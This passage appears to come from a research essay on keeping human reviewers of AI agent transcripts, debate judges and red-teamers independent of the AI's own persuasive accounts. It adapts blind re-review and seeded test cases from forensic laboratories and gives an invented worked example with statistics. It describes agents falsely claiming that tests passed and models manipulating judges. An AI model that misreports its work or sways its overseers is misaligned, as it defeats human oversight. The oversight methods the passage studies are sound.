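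Seeded cases will show whether the help is sufficient. If reviewers reject runs with seeded failures no more often than sound runs, their first verdicts don't help identify faulty runs. The team then needs reviewers with more expertise, or has to accept that it is relying on the agent's account.

### Reasons for changing a verdict

When a reviewer changes her verdict after a release, she writes down why and cites the part of the log that changed her mind. She can't cite the agent's summary instead, though she may have used it to find that part of the log.

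This record does not prevent bias, as Dror and colleagues pointed out about the original form of sequential unmasking. A reviewer can find a respectable reason for a change that the agent's confident tone caused. Telling her to resist that influence is unlikely to be enough because, according to *Biased and Biasing*, willpower doesn't remove cognitive bias, and trying to suppress it can make it stronger.

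For this reason, the protocol should also limit changes to verdicts, most strictly when the reviewer was confident at first, as Dror and colleagues suggest for forensic examiners. A reviewer who was less than 80% confident in her verdict could change it by giving a reason. Changing a more confident "fail" to a "pass" would require a second reviewer, who had seen only the first release, to judge the run. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, and nobody has tested such a rule on people who review AI systems. Requiring a second reviewer only for changes from "fail" to "pass" would make the whole process stricter, which makes sense if missing a failure does more harm than raising a false alarm.

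The software should also record what appeared on the reviewer's screen, in what order and for how long, and which sections were collapsed. If an agent's claim later turns out to be false, the team can find everyone who read it.

*Labels Are Not Endpoints* locked its review records with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. A hash can show that nobody altered a verdict afterwards, but not that the reviewers never discussed the case with each other. The project relies on its authors' word that the reviewers were independent and blinded.

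### Blind re-review and seeded cases

Houston's public crime laboratory already uses both of the remaining safeguards. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced blind verification for firearms evidence, in which the second analyst doesn't know what the first one found. It was also mixing test samples into ordinary casework in three of its nine disciplines, so that analysts could not tell whether a case was real.

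Making the test samples convincing took effort. *The Implementation of Blind Proficiency Testing in Drug Analysis* (Evans, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes how the quality team met narcotics sergeants to learn how they packaged evidence, and got permission to use the police's own forms and envelopes. The laboratory's computer system exchanged data with the police's, which could have exposed a sample as a test. Illegal drugs were the hardest item to obtain. The effort seems to have worked. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples from 2015 to 2018 and completed 901, and that analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

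A seeded agent transcript needs the same care. The evaluation team might take a sound run, remove the command that ran the tests, put a bug in the final code and leave the agent's claim that all tests passed. Timestamps and file sizes must still be consistent, and the review software must not show that the transcript was edited. Real failures from earlier evaluations avoid some of these problems, if no reviewer has seen them.

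Someone also has to confirm that each seeded flaw is real. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) had an expert check 12 pairs of sound and defective programs. The expert accepted them all after about five minutes per pair, but was one of the paper's authors and knew which version was supposed to be defective. *Tampered ML* (2026) has a better procedure for flaws planted in machine-learning experiments. Its reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one, or "unclear". They learn what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judge whether it was fair and consequential. In a release review, people who didn't work on the seeded run should make that second judgment, because a reviewer who missed a flaw has a reason to call it unfair.

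### An example with 400 transcripts

A developer has 400 agent transcripts to review before deciding whether to release a model. The case manager has seeded 20 failures among them, or 5%, the share the Houston laboratory aimed for. Another 20 are runs the team has checked exhaustively and knows to be sound. The remaining 360 are ordinary runs, and a second reviewer will read 40 of these blind. Reviewers know that some cases are tests, but not which or how many. All the results below are invented.

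The table compares verdicts before reviewers saw the agent's account with their final verdicts. For simplicity, it assumes that nobody chose "can't tell".

| Known cases | Right at first | Right at the end | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seeded failures | 14 | 11 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| 20 sound runs | 17 | 19 | 0 of 17 | 2 of 3 |
| All 40 | 31 | 30 | 4 of 31 | 3 of 9 |

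Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the catch rate fell from 70% to 55%. The sound runs help explain the drop, because reviewers wrongly failed three of them at first and only one at the end. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.56 to 1.77 and their criterion (c) from 0.26 to 0.76. They had become more lenient but no worse at telling faulty work from sound work. The team could not have known this from the seeded failures alone.

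These numbers are very uncertain. *Catching One in Five* uses Wilson intervals for batches as small as nine, and they suit this example too. If p is the observed proportion, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Catching 14 of 20 seeded failures gives an interval of 48% to 85%, and catching 11 gives 34% to 74%. Even if reviewers caught all 20, the interval would extend down to 84%.

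Because the same reviewers judged the same cases twice, the flips are a fairer test of the change than the overlap between those intervals. On the seeded failures, there were four harmful flips and one helpful one. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen 37.5% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. With 100 seeded failures and the same proportions (20 harmful flips and 5 helpful ones), a split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.4% of the time. A developer could reach 100 by combining five similar reviews, provided that its reviewers and methods changed little between them.

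The known cases also help to interpret verdicts on the 360 ordinary runs. Suppose reviewers failed 76 of these at first. If H is the catch rate and F the rate of false alarms, then

estimated faulty runs = (runs failed − F × 360) ÷ (H − F) = (76 − 54) ÷ (0.70 − 0.15) = 40.

On these figures, the reviewers first failed 76 runs, of which 28 were faulty and 48 were sound, and missed 12 faulty ones. After reading the agent's account, they would fail only about 38 runs, 22 of them faulty, and miss 18 faulty ones. Someone who saw only the final verdicts might think the model had failed half as often as the first verdicts suggested.

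The estimate of 40 is uncertain, because three false alarms in 20 sound runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 5% to 36%. At 21%, false alarms alone would account for all 76 failed runs. Before the release decision, experts should therefore investigate every run that a reviewer failed at either stage. Seeded failures may also be easier or harder to spot than the model's real ones, and the formula can't correct for that.

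For the 40 runs that two people read, the team compares the verdicts they gave before seeing the agent's account. Say that both failed 5, both passed 28 and they disagreed on 7, with the original reviewer failing 3 of these and the second reviewer 4. They agreed on 33 of 40, or 82.5%. But most runs passed, so they would often have agreed by chance. The original reviewer failed 8 of 40 and the second 9 of 40, which makes chance agreement (8/40 × 9/40) + (32/40 × 31/40) = 66.5%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is

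kappa = (0.825 − 0.665) ÷ (1 − 0.665) = 0.48.

If the two reviewers agree much more often after reading the agent's account, the increase is no reason for confidence, because the account may have swayed both in the same direction. *EvoCowork* likewise measures agreement on the labels people gave before disagreements were resolved.

If an ordinary review takes 20 minutes per transcript, 400 transcripts take 133 hours. Reading the same material in a different order should take about as long, say 15 minutes before seeing the agent's account and 5 after. The 40 blind readings, at 15 minutes each, add 10 hours. If the case manager needs 5 minutes per transcript and each of the 40 known cases takes half an hour to prepare, that adds another 53 hours. The whole protocol would then take nearly 50% more time than an ordinary review.

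A developer short on time might do better to let software apply the case manager's rules, with a person checking a sample, than to cut the number of ordinary runs. If it kept all 40 known cases in a batch of 100, failures would be more common than in normal work, and reviewers might watch for them more closely.

### Judges of AI debates

A debate judge has to read the AI's arguments, so the protocol can protect her independence only before and after she reads them. Before reading them, she should record which answer she thinks is right. A developer could copy the method of Carro and colleagues, who showed the judge two statements, asked "Which statement do you think is correct?" and had her give her confidence from 0 to 100.

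Such a record can show where the harm occurs. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, when a consultant argued against what the judge already believed, judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. The forum proposal *Can we trust the judge* would go further by using signal detection theory to model the systematic errors of human debate judges.

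The case manager should also keep judges from learning which side the model favours, by assigning sides at random and removing any sign of the model's usual answer. Judges may still guess, so before the debate researchers could ask them for that guess and their own view, then check whether they later lean towards the side they think the model favours. The question might itself draw attention to the model's preference, so it would be better to ask only some of the judges.

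Carry-over is harder to control, since people's judgments can drift with exposure to an AI even when they always answer first. One remedy is to bring in new judges regularly and have them assess some of the debates that experienced judges assess. If experienced judges side with the model more often than newcomers but are no more accurate, they may need a break from judging it. The people who pick winners for training should not also decide whether the trained model is safe to release. *Biased and Biasing* proposes a similar separation for courts, with one judge deciding whether evidence is admissible and another trying the case.

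A later test without AI would measure carry-over directly. Chan and colleagues used such a test in their witness experiment, retesting people a week later without the chatbot. Debate judges could, working alone, assess one set of claims before their first debate and a similar set a week after their last. Half of them should get the two sets in the opposite order, in case one is harder. People who judged no debates should take both tests too, because anyone's answers may change with practice.

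### Red-team reviewers

A red-teamer who spends hours trying to make a model misbehave is exposed to its influence throughout the conversation. By the end, she has read its excuses, got used to its tone and perhaps come to like the model. She can't give her verdict before this exposure, because she has nothing to judge until the conversation begins.

Before she starts, the red-teamer can still write down what she suspects and what would count as a failure, for example "The model gives working instructions for bypassing the alarm, with or without a warning." *Biased and Biasing* similarly advises crime-scene investigators to form their own hypothesis from the scene before they hear the police's. She then records her verdict as soon as the model has acted, before she asks it to explain itself. Many red-teamers will want to ask immediately, because the explanation is often the most interesting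 part of the conversation.

Someone other than the red-teamer should give the final verdict. This judge should see the request and what the model did, but not the model's justification or the red-teamer's opinion. If the text itself is harmful, as with dangerous instructions, the judge may need to see only that text. If the model manipulated someone gradually, the harm may depend on the whole conversation, and excerpts would hide the failure. The case manager would then have to show the judge the whole conversation, and the report should mark the verdict as exposed.

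Red-teamers may also be biased against the model. If they earn a bonus for every successful attack, they have a reason to count doubtful ones. *Biased and Biasing* warns about the same kind of incentive in forensic laboratories paid only for convictions. Using a blind reader who earns no bonus protects against this bias and against being charmed by the model. The team can check the readers by mixing in conversations in which the model clearly misbehaved or clearly did not, and counting both kinds of error as in the example with 400 transcripts.
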